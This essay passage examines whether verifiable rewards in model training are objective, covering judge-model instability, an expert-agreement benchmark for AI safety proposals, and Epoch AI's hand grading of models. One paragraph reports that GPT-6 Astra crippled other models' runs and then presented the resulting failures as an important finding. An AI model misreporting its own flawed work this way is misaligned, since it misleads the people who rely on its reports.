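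Measuring effects also leaves out some of what people wanted. Learning gain comes closest to covering a whole task, but even a good test of what a student learned doesn't show whether the tutor was sarcastic.

A reward calculated by a program can still depend on a model's opinion. In RLVER, a model scores the simulated user's mood, and a program divides that score by 100. The program does the division without error, but there is no real person whose feelings could show that the score was wrong.

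Rewarding a model for matching another judge's scores can look more objective, because a program can check exactly whether two numbers match. But if a large judge model gives a dull story 9 out of 10, a smaller judge trained to reproduce its scores earns the reward by also giving the story 9. Any opinion can be made verifiable in this way. For example, a developer could ask a critic to rank a hundred poems, then reward a model for predicting the critic's choices. Every reward would depend on the critic's taste, even though a program could check the predictions with perfect reliability.

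### The case for deciding in advance

Setting a tolerance for a verifiable reward requires judgement, as does scoring a letter with a judge model. But the programmer sets the tolerance once, before seeing any responses, and in a line of code that other people can read, which is a considerable advantage.

Verdicts made afresh each time tend to be unstable. In *TASTE* (2026), Baig, Joren and Benton asked language models to choose the better of two research proposals. Swapping their order changed the models' stated probabilities by as much as 25 percentage points. GRPO can turn small differences in score into large training updates. An unstable judge may therefore lead it to favour one of several equally good answers for no reason, whereas a fixed check gives them all the same score.

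People can also dispute a published decision. Xin had to decide which forms of answer each program should handle, called this "a judgement call", and released the decisions so that others could contest them. Someone who objects to the tolerance of one part in ten thousand can change it and rescore all the old answers. By contrast, if a judge model prefers solemn obituaries, there is no line of code for a critic to correct.

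These advantages depend on developers publishing their decisions. According to Xin, papers almost never report how researchers configured the verifier, even though two configurations of the same program can disagree about half the time. A mistake in a fixed check also affects every response it applies to, whereas an inconsistent judge's random errors may partly cancel out.

Deciding in advance also requires foresight, which was the difficulty with the obituary's rubric. The programs that Huang and colleagues tested rejected correct answers because no rule covered them. In mathematics, however, anyone who notices that "180 minutes" means "3 hours" can add the missing rule, and nobody will object.

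Developers can also make a judge model repeatable by freezing it, fixing the order of the texts and saving its scores. This removes some of the noise and lets other people inspect the results, but the scores are still subjective.

### Agreement as a substitute for truth

Wei's first condition treats objective truth and general agreement as the same thing, but they can differ. For centuries nearly every astronomer agreed that the sun went round the earth, and a sum has a right answer even if a whole class disagrees about it. But where nobody can check what is true, developers may have nothing better than agreement to use.

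Baig and colleagues faced this problem at Anthropic, the company that develops Claude. They wanted to know whether models could tell good proposals for AI safety research from bad ones. Some of this research concerns risks from systems that do not exist yet, so its value is hard to measure now. "We have to use human judgment as ground truth," they write of the hardest tasks to verify, and because people often disagree, they looked for cases where people agreed. They built their benchmark as follows:

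1. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals in response to 45 research questions.
2. Ten researchers took part, four for each question. They scored each proposal from 1 to 5 and reported how confident they were.
3. The four researchers split into two pairs, discussed their disagreements within each pair, and revised their scores.
4. The benchmark kept pairs of proposals for which one researcher was strongly confident after the discussion and had scored one proposal at least two points higher than the other.

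Baig and colleagues measured agreement by comparing each researcher's preferences with those of the two researchers in the other discussion pair. Guessing would produce agreement about half the time. The table covers pairs of proposals written for the same question.

| Preferences included | Comparisons | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| All, before discussion | 370 | 53% |
| All, after discussion | 353 | 49% |
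| Strong confidence, after discussion | 65 | 68% |
| Strong confidence and a gap of at least two points, after discussion | 19 | 83% |

Discussion alone did not make the researchers agree more with colleagues outside their pair. Agreement rose when Baig and colleagues discarded the less confident preferences, and rose again when they discarded the small differences, but this left only 19 of 353 comparisons, about 5 percent. To make the benchmark large enough to be useful, they added pairs of proposals written for different questions, which gave 92 pairs with an estimated agreement of 77 percent.

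This is a sensible way to build a test. If experts choose between two proposals no more consistently than chance, a model's failure to match one expert's choice is weak evidence about the model. But the recorded discussions show that the discarded cases were of several kinds. Baig and colleagues attribute 17 percent of the disagreements to someone misreading a proposal and 9 percent to someone not knowing about earlier work, which are errors that a test can reasonably leave out.

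In another 23 percent, the researchers disagreed on factual questions, such as how well a technique would work in new situations. One of them may well have been right, and an experiment might show which. In 21 percent, they weighed a proposal's importance, novelty and chance of success differently, which an experiment could not settle. A filter that keeps only clear preferences tends to remove misreadings, open factual questions and differences in values alike.

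A perfect score on the remaining pairs would have shown that a model could recognise proposals that most of these researchers considered clearly better. The model might still have chosen badly where the researchers were divided, which is where a research group may most want help. An original proposal could also be more likely to divide people than a competent, familiar one. If developers used only pairs with clear agreement as a reward, the model would practise on the easy choices and apply whatever it learned to the hard ones.

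The agreement also came from ten people recruited through one fellowship programme and one research centre, so it may reflect shared tastes, as it may have among the creative-writing graduates. Researchers can check this for proposals by carrying out the projects and seeing which ones produce useful results. Baig and colleagues mention studies that have compared predictions about research ideas with experimental results. Agreement about a proposal can therefore stand in for results that may come later, but no later experiment could show whether a letter of condolence was tactful.

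The best model, Claude Fable 5, matched the researchers' preferences in 60 percent of pairs, and almost all the others did no better than chance. Part of the disagreement came from a decision about what counted as good. Both the researchers and the models had instructions not to focus on how well a proposal answered the question that had prompted it, but the models still gave this a lot of weight. Fable 5 matched the researchers on 69 percent of the 74 pairs written for different questions, which implies that it usually disagreed with them on the other 18. Researchers who cared about answering the question could have preferred some of the proposals that Fable 5 chose.

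### A tie on benchmarks and a 17-point gap

If tasks suit benchmarks because people agree on what counts as success, a collection of benchmarks may be a poor measure of work that requires judgement. The research group Epoch AI combines the results of many benchmarks into a single index, and it also gives models tasks from its own work that require judgement, such as designing graphics and planning research projects. Its staff grade the results by hand against criteria they would apply to an employee.

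*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, November 2026) reported that none of six models met Epoch's standard for employees. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra were roughly level on the index, but when graded by hand, Fable 5.2 averaged 82 percent and GPT-6.2 Astra 65 percent.

The two measures had agreed a month earlier. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, gives index scores of 166 and 164 for the previous versions, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, report that both scored 65 percent when Epoch graded them by hand. The index alone therefore does not show whether models that tie on it also tie in practical work or differ widely.

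Hong and colleagues describe an experiment in which GPT-6 Astra limited the length of other models' responses so severely that 22 percent of the runs could not return an answer. It then reported these failures as an important finding about the models. A person had to look for this fault, but recognising it did not require taste, since anyone can confirm it by checking the settings. It would therefore be a mistake to conclude that the 17 points measure a subjective quality that benchmarks cannot detect.

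In another task, Fable 5.1 produced a cluttered chart and an Epoch designer produced a clean one. People could count the labels on each chart, but calling one "cluttered" means it has too many to communicate well, and that is a judgement about how it was made. A single average of 65 percent combines both kinds of fault. To find out how much of the later gap depends on judgement, Epoch could compare the two models separately on the criteria that outsiders can check and on the rest.

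Hand grading also reflects the graders' standards, and another organisation might have ranked the models differently. But Epoch's own standards are the relevant ones when it decides whether to hand over a task. It had already dropped a simple chart-making task from the test because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try.

Being verifiable creates another problem for benchmarks. Karpathy described a loss of trust in them in the same review where he called verifiable rewards objective. Because a program can score benchmarks, developers can train models on very similar tasks, and the scores then rise faster than the models' general ability. Hong and colleagues compare this to teaching a pupil to pass the SAT. Such training could make models tie on an index even if they differ in other work, although Epoch's results do not show that this happened here.

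### The claim that survives

Verifiable rewards let people make some judgements before training instead of for every response. For a task with an independent outcome, people decide what counts as success and how to check it. A program can then score millions of responses without anyone judging how well the model performed. The initial decisions can still be subjective, but making them in advance is enough to explain why verifiable rewards have worked so well in mathematics and code.

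For the other tasks, the claim holds only for the part or effect that the check measures. Counting the words in a letter requires no literary opinion, and a later test can measure a pupil's learning without anyone judging the lesson. Neither check makes the reward for the whole letter or lesson objective, because someone still has to decide how much the measured part or effect matters compared with the rest.

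A developer can find out whether a reward has this advantage by asking what would show that one of its scores was wrong. If a verifier accepts 10,001 as the population of a town with 10,000 people, a recount exposes the mistake. If a pupil passes a test by copying, a new test without help will probably reveal it. If a language model rates a simulated client's mood at 75, another model may rate it at 40, and there is no real client who could settle the disagreement.
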